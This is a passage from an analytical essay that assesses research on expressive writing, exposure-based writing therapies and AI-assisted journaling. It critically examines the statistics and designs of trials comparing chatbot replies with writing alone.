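Bui and colleagues had no group that wrote without AI, so they can't say whether either kind of help is better than none. The two kinds also differed in timing, and one second is very quick, since someone who pauses that long may only be choosing a word.

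Gratitude writing is also an easy test for AI suggestions. A stock phrase may do little harm in a thank-you letter, but in a painful entry the next few words may be what the writer is trying to work out. Suppose the promotion writer types "I said congratulations and then" and the AI offers "went home feeling humiliated". She can reject the suggestion, but only after reading it. One participant in the gratitude study complained of having something in mind, "then boom, I am reading what it is writing". Bui and colleagues also cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated AI model affected people's own views, so an AI's wording may change what the writer thinks as well as the text.

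### Losing an individual style

AI wording could also make people's journals sound alike. A study in *Nature Human Behaviour* analysed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, essays and political speeches. *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), from the science news service Scimex, reports that variation in style dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared and that heavier use of AI continued to reduce the complexity of the language, although the overall meaning of the texts didn't change.

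Most of those texts were public, and people may write differently in a diary. The part of the study about editing is more relevant. The researchers took writing by people who had filled in a questionnaire about their personal traits, had AI models edit it, and tried to work out the traits from each version. They were less accurate with the edited version. The researchers suggest that AI could hide clues to a person's identity, personality and mental health.

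If the benefit of journaling comes from finding the words, the writer has already had it by the time an AI edits them. The edits can still matter later, because some people show entries to a friend or therapist, who may notice what an odd phrase reveals, and others reread them years later. Editing would also distort researchers' word counts, as AI questions can.

Two Harvard students, Ori Shemer and Zak Vaneck, reached a more reassuring conclusion in a smaller project. They compared ten years of human writing online with ChatGPT's answers and found no sign that human writing was moving towards ChatGPT's style, although 88% of people in a preliminary survey thought that human and machine writing were becoming more alike. Avi Blizovsky describes the project in the Hebrew article *Humans Are Not Starting to Write Like ChatGPT* (2026).

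The two findings may be compatible, because the larger study measured how much texts vary and the students measured whether people are starting to write like ChatGPT. People could keep their own style when they write for themselves and lose it when they let an AI edit what they wrote. If so, a journal that only asks questions is unlikely to make people's styles more alike, but one that rewrites entries might.

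The students also found that ChatGPT used about three times as many words of empathy as people did, and said less about itself and its experiences. That is reasonable for a chatbot, which hasn't experienced anything. But a diary written this way would be worse, because it would say more about feelings and less about what happened.

### Summaries of past entries

An AI can also summarise weeks of entries. If the narrative account is right, this could be useful, because a short version of events is easier to remember and set aside. But a summary written after the first evening may come too soon. In Pennebaker's analysis of six studies, the people whose health improved kept changing how they explained things over the days of writing.

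The AI's summary could then influence later entries. Suppose the AI shortens the promotion writer's first entry to "You regret not speaking up at work", leaving out her suspicion that the company had already decided. The next day, it uses that summary to ask what makes it hard for her to speak up. Her new entry is all about speaking up, and the AI makes the same point more firmly in its next summary. By the end of the week, her suspicion about the company no longer comes up, although she never rejected it.

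A summary can also add things. "You felt humiliated when Colin got the job" is a plausible reading of her entry, but she never wrote it. If she rereads the summary a month later, she may remember feeling humiliated that evening.

Research on listeners gives some idea of how easily other people affect a memory, though it deals more with forgetting than with false details. Bavelas and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which people who retold a story to a distracted listener later remembered less of it. But in the study of 128 pairs of friends, attentive listening made no difference to what speakers remembered roughly four weeks later. The review *Empathy-Mediated Narrative Reconstruction of Autobiographical Memory* argues that telling a story to an empathic listener can change the memory for both people, but notes that direct evidence about listeners is limited.

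One conversation may therefore have little lasting effect. A written summary could have more, because the writer can reread it and it looks like a record of what she said. Her own entry is her best protection, as long as she can still find it and checks it.

### The promotion entry, written twice

Suppose the AI asks the promotion writer, "What happened in the spring?" and she tries again. This version is invented, like the original:

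> In March my manager asked who would like to take on more. I said I'd be happy to help out. Colin said he wanted to lead. I thought six years would speak for me. Then the group email came, and I said congratulations and went and sat in the car. I still don't know if they'd already picked him by March, but I didn't say I wanted to lead.

Now suppose she asks the AI to turn her first entry into a story instead. It might produce this:

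> After six years of dedicated work, I learned from a group email that Colin had been made team lead. I congratulated him, then sat in my car for twenty minutes, trying not to cry. I should have spoken up in the spring, but I stayed silent. It was painful to learn that my voice matters, and next time I will speak up.

The AI's version might well score higher for coherence, because it has a clear time, place and order, a theme, and a conclusion. But the AI invented the tears. She had written that she should have spoken up "more", which suggests she had said something, but in the AI's version she stays silent. It also leaves out her suspicion that the company had already decided, and the fact that she hasn't told anyone at home. The AI also supplied the lesson at the end, which may be the part she remembers.

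Her own version has no lesson, and it leaves open whether the company had already chosen Colin. It adds a meeting that the first entry left out and a difference between two words that she may not have noticed before. The AI still influenced her version somewhat by asking about the spring and not about the company's decision.

Stricter instructions could have stopped the AI from inventing the tears and the lesson, but it still couldn't have written about the meeting in March because she hadn't mentioned it yet.

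## Exposure, and writing with a therapist's feedback

People who write the story of a bad event have to stay with the memory for a while. According to the exposure account, writing helps because they learn during that time that remembering does them no harm. If so, a comforting reply halfway through could make writing less effective by letting them stop too soon.

The best older evidence on writing that gets a reply comes from trials in which a therapist helped people write. Compared with a waiting list, therapist-assisted writing has nearly twice the effect of standard expressive writing on PTSD symptoms. But much of that advantage comes from trials run by the people who developed the treatments, and a more direct test found no extra benefit from a therapist's guidance.

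### How exposure works

Suppose a car hit a driver's door at a junction last year. The squeal of brakes now terrifies him, though it meant little to him before the crash. He takes the long way to work and pushes the memory away whenever it comes back. Each time, he feels better for a moment, which makes him more likely to do the same again, and he never finds out what would happen if he didn't.

Exposure therapy is meant to break this habit. *Behavioral Treatments for Alcohol Use Disorder and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* explains the principle as presenting a reminder repeatedly without the event that made it frightening. In prolonged exposure, an established treatment for PTSD, patients relive the event in imagination during sessions and face real reminders outside them. For the driver, a session in imagination might go like this:

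1. He recalls the crash in detail, including the glare, the bang and the smell of the airbag.
2. His distress rises to 8 out of 10.
3. He stays with the memory, and nothing terrible follows. He doesn't lose control, and no car hits him.
4. His distress falls to 5 by the end of the session. A week later it starts at 6 and ends at 3.

Fear may fade because a person gets used to the memory, or because he learns that he was wrong about it. *Left Write Hook*, the plan for a trial of boxing and writing for trauma survivors, takes the second view. The researchers hope that writing will teach people that their memories are not dangerous and that the distress is bearable and passes. Some therapists now build the whole session around this kind of learning. *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD* tested a single session of exposure that focused on disproving what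 the patient expected to happen.

Exposure matters most for people whose memories frighten them, so this account doesn't fit the missed promotion well. The woman in the car is humiliated, not afraid of remembering the group email, and Colin will still be her boss however often she goes over it.

### Does ordinary expressive writing provide exposure?

If writing works through exposure, people should write about the same event each time, in detail, without stopping while their distress is still high. They should also be less upset by the last session than by the first.

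Some earlier findings fit the exposure explanation. In the 1986 study, the blood pressure of students who wrote about facts and feelings rose only in the first session. A single session of story writing was followed by extra avoidance.

Other findings don't fit. In Smyth's meta-analysis, the studies with the most upset writers didn't show larger benefits. *Therapeutic Writing Interventions for Adults With Chronic Pain*, a review, describes several studies in which writing about stress made people feel worse. This usually passed within three to four months, but by ten months their well-being had shown little or no lasting improvement.

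The standard procedure may be a weak dose of exposure because it lets people change topics. Hevey and Wilczkiewicz point out that many later researchers required participants to write about the same event throughout, to encourage cognitive processing. Ellis, Darnell and Orcutt say in *Written exposure therapy vs expressive writing via telehealth in undergraduates* that three 20-minute sessions of standard expressive writing were not enough to reduce symptoms in people with PTSD. That 2011 result led to a longer and more tightly controlled treatment.

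Writing about the same event each time doesn't suit everyone, however. *Brief transdiagnostic cognitive behavioral therapy and expressive writing for hazardous drinking*, a pilot trial for sexual and gender minority adults, used expressive writing instead of the newer treatment because these adults' troubles were often varied and had built up over time, so there might be no single memory to return to.

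### A comforting reply in the middle of a session

Suppose the driver has just written about the bang when a message appears: "That sounds terrifying. You're safe now, and it's fine to take a break." If he takes the break, he leaves the memory at its worst point, and his relief reinforces the avoidance. If he carries on, he may decide that he coped only because someone was with him. Either way, he learns less about facing the memory himself.

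A question could do the opposite. If he is about to skip the seconds before the crash, asking "What did you see just then?" might keep him on that moment. And someone who is overwhelmed may need comfort more than another ten minutes of exposure. The theory is a reason to be careful about interrupting, but we can't use it to determine when an interruption does more good than harm.

In one trial, 163 students who were still troubled by a stressful experience wrote on a computer for three 30-minute sessions. Some wrote about the experience on their own, and others did so with a therapist's guidance, either before each session or by instant message during it. A control group wrote about managing their time. Contrary to what the researchers expected, six weeks later the students guided during the sessions had done worse than the other groups on several measures. Those guided before each session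 had also done worse on some.

Students who got live messages wrote less and had a weaker emotional reaction to the writing, which is consistent with interrupted exposure. It is uncertain whether the messages did harm, because an earlier analysis of the same trial found that all the groups improved by similar amounts. Neither analysis found that guided writing worked better than writing without guidance. Guidance worked particularly badly for students who were less agreeable, less outgoing or more conscientious. The therapists guided the students' writing as well as soothing them, so the trial tests the effect of comfort only indirectly.

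People who design therapeutic writing usually keep conversation out of the writing itself. In *A pilot randomized controlled trial of online written exposure therapy* (2024), 124 veterans either wrote about a traumatic memory or recounted it aloud, and they chatted online with a peer coach before and after each exposure session.

A reply that comes after the writing can't interrupt it. *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* describes a test of such replies. People wrote for 15 minutes about their most stressful current problem. After they finished, the researchers told most of them that another participant would read the text and respond. A message supposedly from that participant then appeared on the screen. Messages that offered a new way of seeing the problem reduced distress, while comforting messages did no better than no reply. Comfort at the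 end of a session may be harmless, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to reduce distress.

### Combining trials that never met

Few trials have compared standard expressive writing directly with writing that a therapist supports. A network meta-analysis gets round this by also using indirect comparisons. If some trials compare treatment A with a waiting list and others compare treatment B with one, the difference between A and B is:

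A versus B = (A versus waiting list) − (B versus waiting list)

In an invented example, supported writing beats a waiting list by 0.80 and standard writing beats one by 0.40, each with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.10. The indirect estimate of supported writing's advantage over standard writing is the difference, 0.40. Its standard error is √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.14, because it includes the chance error from both comparisons.

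Now suppose that the few direct trials put the advantage at only 0.10, with a standard error of 0.20. The analysis weights each estimate by one divided by its squared standard error, which gives 50 for the indirect evidence and 25 for the direct:

combined advantage = (50 × 0.40 + 25 × 0.10) / 75 = 0.30

The indirect evidence counts twice as much as the direct evidence, although nobody in those trials was randomly assigned between the two kinds of writing. The subtraction is fair only if the two sets of trials are alike in everything except the treatment. If people on the waiting lists in the supported-writing trials did unusually badly, supported writing will look better than standard writing even if it isn't. Analysts therefore check whether the direct and indirect results agree, and call a disagreement "inconsistency".

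### Does feedback double the benefit?

*Comparative efficacy and acceptability of expressive writing treatments compared with psychotherapy* (Gerger, Werner and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to 44 randomised trials with 7,724 people who had symptoms of PTSD after a trauma. Most people in the writing trials had too few symptoms for even a partial diagnosis. The table shows how much each treatment reduced symptoms compared with a waiting list at the latest follow-up, typically about six weeks.

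| Treatment | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhanced writing | 0.81 | 0.61 to 1.02 |
| Psychotherapy | 0.78 | 0.46 to 1.10 |
| Standard expressive writing | 0.43 | 0.21 to 0.65 |
| Neutral writing | 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.61 |

"Enhanced" writing could include a therapist who was present during the sessions, comments on the texts, or more directive instructions that changed between sessions. It also usually involved more or longer sessions than standard writing. Gerger and colleagues say they can't tell whether the content of the treatment or the time spent on it made the difference, so their results don't show that feedback by itself nearly doubles the benefit of writing or makes it as good as psychotherapy.

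The comparisons with waiting lists are a more serious problem. Of the 15 trials of enhanced writing, nine compared it only with a waiting list, and in all nine the researchers had helped develop the treatment they were testing. In these comparisons, the enhanced writing groups also had slightly milder symptoms before they began (a difference of 0.12). When Gerger and colleagues removed the nine trials, enhanced writing was no longer significantly better than standard writing or even neutral writing.

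Feedback may still help. Only six trials of enhanced writing were left, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest advantage. The nine trials may also have had good results partly because the researchers who ran them knew how to deliver the treatment well. But the network as a whole was very inconsistent. Its inconsistency statistic was 49, when chance alone would produce about 10, and removing the nine trials cut it to 18. All 44 trials also had a moderate or high risk of bias.

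The trial with 163 students is a better test of whether guidance adds anything, because the students who wrote about their experiences had the same number of sessions with or without it. Its results suggest that something other than guidance explains the doubling. But they may not apply to patients, since people with severe symptoms may need more help to face a memory.

Dropout rates also didn't differ significantly between any of the kinds of writing, including enhanced writing, although researchers defined dropout in very different ways.

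### Why did neutral writing do so well?

The last figure in the table is the most surprising. Writing about a trauma did better than a waiting list by 0.43, and writing about something like the day's tasks did better than one by 0.37, a difference of 0.06. On these estimates, about six-sevenths of the apparent benefit of standard writing would not come from writing about the trauma.

The intervals are wide enough that the true difference could be larger, and 0.15, Frattaroli's estimate for expressive writing in general, is quite possible. But exposure can't explain why neutral writing helped at all, since nobody doing it faced a frightening memory. Attention from researchers and the expectation of getting better are more likely reasons. Planning the day may also help some people, as Sbarra suggested after the separation trial. People on a waiting list may also put off dealing with their symptoms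 because they expect treatment later.

The trials also differed in their participants. About two-thirds of those in trials with waiting lists had full or partial PTSD, compared with less than a third in trials with neutral writing. That makes the indirect comparison between neutral writing and a waiting list less trustworthy.

If the figure is roughly right, a journal answered by an AI that achieves an effect of 0.4 against a waiting list helps people only as much as describing their day does.

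### Interapy

Interapy, an online treatment from the Netherlands, is one of the best-known forms of therapist-supported writing. Patients write ten 45-minute essays over five weeks. They begin by describing the trauma in detail, as if it were happening now. Later they write a supportive letter to an imagined friend who has been through the same thing. In a final letter, they look back on the event and ahead to the future. Between essays, a therapist reads their writing and sends comments and instructions for the next part.

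Interapy therefore combines exposure with reframing, some self-distancing and building a story. If it works, any of these could be the reason, with or without the therapist's comments.

*Trauma-focused guided self-help interventions for posttraumatic stress disorder* (Siddaway, Meiser-Stedman and colleagues, 2022) includes four Interapy trials, each with about 50 to 160 participants and a waiting-list control. Across all 17 trials of guided self-help, most of them testing other programmes, the average effect on PTSD symptoms was 0.81, the same as Gerger and colleagues' figure for enhanced writing. But 11 of the 17 compared treatment with a waiting list, and only one compared it with writing about another topic. An earlier meta-analysis, *Writing therapy for posttraumatic stress* (2013), had the same weakness. It found large benefits in five comparisons with waiting lists and no difference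 from cognitive behavioural therapy, but only two trials compared the two therapies.

An AI might be attractive here because of the therapists' workload. In one Interapy trial, therapists spent 7.5 hours on each patient, the same amount of time the patient spent writing. In another, they spent 5.8 hours. An AI could read and answer ten essays in seconds, but these trials can't show how much of the benefit would remain if it replaced the therapist.

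### Written exposure therapy

Denise Sloan and Brian Marx, psychologists who work with American veterans, had the therapist do less. In written exposure therapy, patients write about a single trauma in five weekly sessions. At the first, the therapist explains PTSD and why writing about the trauma should help. The patient then writes for 30 minutes without stopping, and afterwards the therapist briefly asks whether anything made the writing difficult. The next four sessions follow the same pattern. The Center for Deployment Psychology's training slides, *Written Exposure Therapy* (2023), describe scripted instructions, minimal intervention by the therapist and no homework.

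The therapist is quiet for most of the session, but written exposure compares well with therapies that involve much more talking. One of these is cognitive processing therapy, in which patients learn over 12 sessions to question their beliefs about the trauma. Researchers have also compared written exposure with prolonged exposure.

| Year | Comparison treatment | People | Dropped out of written exposure | Dropped out of comparison treatment |
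| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Cognitive processing therapy | 126 | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| 2022 | Cognitive processing therapy | 169 | 23.5% | 45.2% |
| 2023 | Prolonged exposure | 178 | 12.5% | 35.6% |

In all three trials, written exposure was "noninferior", meaning any shortfall was smaller than a margin the researchers had chosen in advance. In the first two, the margin was 10 points on an interview scale from 0 to 80. *A Brief Exposure-Based Treatment vs Cognitive Processing Therapy for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2018) only just met it, because the largest gap between the treatments was 4.31 points but its confidence interval reached 9.99.

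The second trial, reported in *Effect of Written Exposure Therapy vs Cognitive Processing Therapy* (Sloan, Marx and colleagues, 2022), treated members of the American military. Ten weeks after treatment began, symptom scores had fallen by an average of 5.2 points with written exposure and 9.1 with cognitive processing therapy. By 30 weeks they had fallen by 8.9 and 9.3. The margin was also very generous in this trial, because it counted a 10-point difference between the treatments as unimportant, and neither treatment improved average scores by that much. The 30-week results also rest on few people, since Sloan and colleagues could tell whether patients had reliably improved by then for only 68 of the 169.

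The 2023 result is more convincing. Tumolo reports in *Written Exposure Therapy on Par With Prolonged Exposure Therapy for PTSD* that the two treatments never differed by more than 2.42 points, although prolonged exposure took 8 to 15 sessions of 90 minutes.

Dropout rates are lower partly because a five-session treatment gives people fewer chances to leave. In the military trial, 24% of each group had left before completing five sessions. But length doesn't fully explain the difference, since most people who dropped out of cognitive processing therapy in the 2018 trial left early.

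None of these three trials had an untreated group, so they can't show how much people would have improved without treatment. A trial with 120 Afghan girls who had survived an attack on their school did include an untreated group. *Child public health interventions for conflict-affected populations* reports that a version of written exposure in small groups reduced the girls' symptoms more than no treatment did, and about as much as group cognitive behavioural therapy. The gains were still there three months later.

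More recent results are less favorable to written exposure. *Pragmatic Comparative Effectiveness of Primary Care Treatments for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2025) describes a trial with 700 patients at ordinary clinics. The researchers expected written exposure to work better than common antidepressants. After four months, scores on an 80-point questionnaire had fallen by 12.1 points with written exposure and 14.0 with the drugs, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 31.5% of patients assigned to written exposure completed all the sessions. Among patients who hadn't improved on a drug, scores fell by 2.3 points for those who added written exposure and 9.2 for those who switched to another drug.

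*Written exposure therapy as treatment for comorbid PTSD and SUD*, a 2026 meta-analysis, covers people who have both PTSD and a substance use disorder. Its largest effect came from a small early study that combined the writing with training in how to control drinking, so that effect can't be attributed to the writing alone. The Swedish health technology agency, SBU, looked for trials of written exposure in its report *Written Exposure Therapy (WET) vid posttraumatiskt stressyndrom*, and most of the nine papers it found came from one research group.

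People who use an AI journal also lack some of the protection these patients had. The 2018 trial excluded people at high risk of suicide and people with psychosis. In the military trial, patients doing written exposure had more problems that the researchers attributed to the study, most often anxiety. Their therapists could notice these problems, but someone using a journaling app may have nobody to tell.

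### One therapist, two kinds of writing

Ellis, Darnell and Orcutt came closer to testing what the therapist adds. They gave 33 students with raised PTSD symptoms either written exposure therapy or an expanded form of expressive writing, both by video call. Both groups wrote about one traumatic event for 30 minutes a week over five weeks. This removed the usual differences in time and topic, but the treatments still differed in the explanation of PTSD, the writing instructions, and the therapist's check-ins and feedback. The same therapist delivered both treatments, so neither group had the advantage of a better therapist.

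Symptoms fell by an average of 16.3 points with written exposure and 8.7 with expressive writing. Reliable improvement was also more common with written exposure (61.5% against 20%). But the rate at which symptoms fell from session to session didn't differ between the groups.

The 61.5% improvement rate for written exposure seems to leave out five students. The researchers assigned 18 students to that treatment, and with 18 or fewer, 61.5% can only mean 8 out of 13. If none of the missing five improved, the rate drops to 44%, and the difference from expressive writing is no longer statistically significant. The therapist also knew which treatment each student was getting and could have put more energy into one treatment. Ellis and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that researchers still need to test the changes to expressive writing separately.

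In *Efficacy and Possible Mechanisms of Change in Written Exposure Therapy in Undergraduates*, a dissertation apparently based on the same trial, Ellis (2022) concluded that the two treatments had similar outcomes. Only the students in written exposure showed signs of extinction, the weakening of a learned fear through repeated exposure. If the outcomes really were similar, the expressive writers improved through some other mechanism. But with 33 students, the trial could easily have missed a real difference in improvement.

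## Experiments that compare AI replies with writing alone

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which everyone does standard expressive writing and only some people get AI replies. It would take such an experiment to find out what the replies add, because the trials of therapist-assisted writing don't show this.

The experiments that come closest to comparing AI replies with writing alone suggest that people feel better for a few minutes after chatting with an AI, and that they keep using a program for longer if it replies to them. None has shown that people who get replies are better off weeks later than people who write without them. But most were too small to detect a benefit as modest as that of expressive writing, and in two of them the writing was only a sentence or two at a time.

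### Five minutes of chat against one minute of writing

Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, compared 334 Americans who chatted with an AI to 193 who wrote journal entries. Both groups answered the same questions, on twelve topics ranging from gratitude and a perfect day to guilt, depression and hurt feelings. The journal writers spent about a minute on each topic. The chatters each discussed three topics, picked at random. After they answered the question on a topic, OpenAI's GPT-4 replied and the conversation went on for four to six minutes. The researchers had told the AI to be empathic and to help people explore their emotions.

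After each entry or conversation, people rated their current happiness from 0 to 100. The chatters were happier than the writers after nine of the twelve topics, and the gap was widest for the most painful ones. In a model adjusted for age, sex, education and depression, the chatters were no happier than the writers after discussing gratitude, but about 18 points happier after discussing hurt feelings.

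However, Heffner and colleagues randomly assigned only the topics, not who chatted and who wrote. They describe two separate samples, each with its own recruitment target. They also reworded a thirteenth topic for the chatters because the journal version was awkward, which suggests that the journal group came first. The chatters were 45 years old on average and 43% were women, while the writers were 37 on average and 62% were women. Random assignment would almost never produce differences that large in groups of this size.

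Adjusting for age and sex helps, but the adjusted model doesn't include how happy people were before they started. The first messages from people who chatted with the AI are somewhat reassuring, because they were about as long as the journal entries and just as negative or positive. So the two groups seem to have approached the topics in the same way until the AI replied.

The difference in timing is harder to dismiss. Writers rated their happiness about a minute after the question brought back a painful memory, and chatters did so after about five minutes. If the distress fades quickly, the chatters would have looked happier even if the AI had sent them nothing. Fading can't be the whole explanation, because good feelings should fade too and leave the chatters less happy than the writers after pleasant topics, but as a group the chatters were slightly happier after those as well.

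The journal group wasn't doing expressive writing. Its entries averaged 12 words, leaving out common words such as "the" and "and". Even if the full entries were two or three times as long, they were closer in length to text messages than to 20-minute essays. The researchers also measured happiness only straight afterwards, so the study could at best show that people felt some relief, not that they recovered.

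### Sentiment prediction errors

To explain why chatting might cheer people up, Heffner and colleagues borrowed an idea from research on rewards. In earlier experiments, people's happiness from minute to minute depended on prediction errors, the differences between what they got and what they had expected. The researchers treated the emotional tone of a message, or its sentiment, as a kind of reward. GPT-4 rated the tone of everything people wrote from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), and the researchers calculated the errors like this:

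first error = tone of the first message − 5

each later error = tone of that message − tone of the first message

Their model then predicts how far a person's happiness will be above or below a baseline:

change in happiness = 2.20 × first error + 0.55 × average middle error + 0.97 × last error

Suppose the woman who missed the promotion sends the AI three messages, with tones of 2, 4 and 6. Her errors are −3, +2 and +4, so the model predicts her happiness will be 1.6 points below her baseline. If she had written only the first message, as a journal entry, it would predict 6.6 points below. The model predicts that she will be five points happier after the chat than after the journal entry.

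The researchers fitted the model to the conversations alone, yet its predictions also matched the journal writers' average happiness fairly well (r = .47).

But nobody asked people what tone they expected. The first message stands in for the expectation, and a little algebra then removes it. If a, b and c are the tones of the first, middle and last messages:

2.20(a − 5) + 0.55(b − a) + 0.97(c − a) = 0.68a + 0.55b + 0.97c − 11

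The right-hand side of the equation is a weighted sum of how positive the messages were. For conversations of three or more messages, a theory without expectations would fit the data equally well. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who feel better write more cheerfully.

In the messages, the AI was more positive than the user in 90% of cases. On negative topics, users' messages became almost a point more positive with each exchange, while on positive topics they became slightly less positive. The AI's previous message also had more influence when the topic was negative, accounting for 69% of the explained variation in the tone of the user's next message, compared with 46% when the topic was positive.

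Some of the rise was probably inevitable, since people had just described the worst of their problem in their first message. But Heffner and colleagues worry that an AI that steers people towards cheerful subjects could distract them from deeper work on the problem. If writing helps through exposure or through working out what happened, this distraction would make it less helpful, even while raising happiness ratings taken straight afterwards.

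### One session with a relationship chatbot

*The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) reports a fairer comparison. The 258 participants, most of them British, each had a specific problem with their partner. The researchers randomly assigned 130 to talk to Amanda and 128 to a writing task. Each task took 15 to 30 minutes.

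Amanda was GPT-4o with instructions to behave like a relationship therapist. It was to reflect back what people wrote, validate them, ask one question at a time and give no advice for at least ten exchanges. The writing task had four steps:

1. Describe a recent disagreement factually, without thoughts or feelings.
2. Describe how a neutral person who wants the best for everyone would see it, and what good might come of it.
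3. Explain what makes it hard to take that view during an argument.
4. Plan how to take it over the next two weeks.

These instructions combine self-distancing with reframing, and the first step is nearly the opposite of expressive writing. So the experiment compared Amanda with writing that included a good deal of guidance but no replies.

| Average score, before → two weeks after | Amanda | Writing task |
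| --- | --- | --- |
| Distress about the problem | 3.92 → 3.20 | 3.50 → 2.82 |
| Severity of the problem | 4.29 → 3.56 | 3.97 → 3.40 |
| Communication about the problem | 4.63 → 5.30 | 4.62 → 5.33 |
| Relationship satisfaction | 15.89 → 16.46 | 16.58 → 16.95 |
| Well-being | 4.08 → 4.30 | 4.14 → 4.32 |

Thirteen of the 14 measures improved over time, by similar amounts in the two groups. The writers were less distressed about their problem overall than Amanda's users, but they had been so before writing anything. Amanda's users did better on one measure, as they were less likely straight after the session to report avoiding a discussion when their partner tried to start one. This difference was no longer significant two weeks later, and if the 14 measures were unrelated, there would be about an even chance of at least one such result by luck.

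Vowels and colleagues conclude that the chatbot and the writing were comparably effective, but there was no untreated group, so it's possible that neither helped. People who volunteer a problem for a study are often going through a bad patch, and some bad patches end within two weeks without help. The researchers also excluded people who didn't finish the session or couldn't get the chatbot to start, so the results describe only those who completed the session as planned.

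Users rated Amanda's responses 4.35 out of 5 for helpfulness and 4.46 for supportiveness, but only 3.64 for offering new insights. Amanda had no clear advantage over a page of instructions, which is one more reason not to judge replies by how much people like them. The chatbot also missed things a therapist would probably have noticed. The researchers found three conversations with a possible safety concern, and Amanda followed up on only one of them. It didn't check on a person who felt like "just giving up".

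### How small a difference can a trial detect?

The lack of a difference between Amanda and the writing task means little without knowing how large a difference the trial could have found. For a simple comparison of two groups, the standard formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual cut-off for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from aiming for an 80% chance of reaching it. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a moderate effect of 0.5 takes 63 people per group, an effect of 0.3 takes 174, and the average benefit of expressive writing, 0.15, takes about 700.

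Turned around, the formula gives the smallest effect that a trial can reliably detect:

d = √(15.7 / people per group)

With about 129 people per group, the smallest difference the Amanda trial had an 80% chance of detecting was a d of about 0.35, more than twice the average benefit of expressive writing. Two weeks after the session, the groups' well-being scores differed by a d of 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.27 in favour of writing to 0.23 in favour of Amanda. The replies could therefore have raised or lowered well-being by more than expressive writing usually raises it.

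Vowels and colleagues planned the trial to detect an η² of 0.1, which means that a factor accounts for 10% of the variation in scores. They called this a small effect, but it is above their own paper's cut-off for a medium effect, which is 0.06. The cut-off for a small effect is 0.01.

Researchers need fewer participants if they adjust for each person's starting score, because much of the variation between people existed before the experiment. If scores before and after have a correlation of r, the number needed is multiplied by (1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.6, the number needed per group falls from 700 to about 450, and the smallest effect the Amanda trial could reliably detect falls from 0.35 to 0.28.

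In *Digital Journaling Enables Privacy-Preserving Behavioral Phenotyping and Real-time Risk Monitoring at Scale*, Milham, Low and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 young adults with mild to moderate anxiety and depression for an eight-week trial of a journaling app. AI analysed the entries for signs of distress and danger. Anxiety fell a little more in the journaling group than among the controls, with an effect size of 0.16 to 0.19, almost exactly what earlier research on expressive writing would predict. But the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. By the simple formula, detecting an effect of 0.16 takes about 610 people per group, more than the whole trial had.

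### A stranger, a chatbot or a sentence a day

A chatbot's effect on mood right after a session can differ from its effect on loneliness two weeks later. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, reports an experiment with 296 first-semester university students, which Li and colleagues published in a journal in 2026. For two weeks, one group texted daily with another first-year student they didn't know. A second group texted with Sam, a chatbot designed to be a caring friend, and a third wrote one sentence a day about their lives.

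After two weeks, only the students who had texted a fellow student were less lonely. Those who had texted the chatbot Sam were as lonely as those who had written a daily sentence. But students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathy doesn't explain its failure. The students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people also need the chance to give support. That is plausible, but fellow students also differ from a chatbot in practical ways. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that the pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and that a student can invite another to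 a study group or a campus event. By the end, a third of the students in the human group had exchanged contact details.

The comparison between Sam and the daily sentence is the relevant one for whether replies improve on writing, but the two conditions aren't closely matched. The students who used Sam exchanged eight to ten messages a day with it, so they spent more effort as well as getting replies. One sentence a day is also too little writing to test expressive writing's effect on loneliness. The researchers included the daily sentence to rule out the effect of a daily routine. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, and with about 99 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 or larger.

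The results after the experiment are more encouraging for journals that reply. The students who had written alone were the least likely to continue, and those who had used Sam were somewhat more likely to, although few did.

These results don't show that Sam made anyone lonelier. 404 Media reports that another study from the same laboratory followed more than 2,000 people for a year and linked heavier chatbot use to greater loneliness. But lonely people may turn to chatbots more often, which could explain the link.

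### Cancer survivors with an AI or a clinician

*AI‐Enhanced Versus Clinician‐Guided Expressive Writing for Improving Psychological Well‐Being* (2026) reports a four-week trial of expressive writing with 120 cancer survivors. The researchers randomly assigned equal numbers to write with AI support, write with a clinician's online guidance, or receive usual care, and 111 participants completed the trial.

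| Outcome | AI against usual care (d) | Clinician against usual care (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depression | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Anxiety | 0.59 | 0.66 |

These are large benefits. The effect on depression of writing with the AI is about six times the average effect of unanswered writing, and the meta-analysis of breast cancer patients by Zhou and colleagues found no psychological benefit from writing. Support may make writing far more effective, or the benefits may look large because usual care is a weak comparison. A waiting list was also a weak comparison in the network analysis of PTSD trials, where even neutral writing did better by 0.37.

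The trial can't separate these explanations, because nobody wrote without support.

The researchers describe the AI and the clinicians as similarly effective for depression and anxiety. But with about 37 people per group at the end, the gap of 0.06 for depression has a margin of error of almost half a standard deviation in either direction, which is far too wide to show that the AI was as good as the clinicians.

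Clinicians did reduce fear of progression, patients' fear that their illness will return or get worse, more than the AI (d = 0.62). The researchers attribute this to human empathy, and in interviews people valued the connection with a clinician, though they found the AI easier to reach and less stigmatising. But a clinician may also have known something about cancer that made a fear seem less likely to come true, and a patient might reasonably trust that more than an AI's reassurance. Resilience, the fourth outcome, improved in all three groups, including usual care, so some of the survivors' recovery was happening anyway.

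### The same exercises with and without AI

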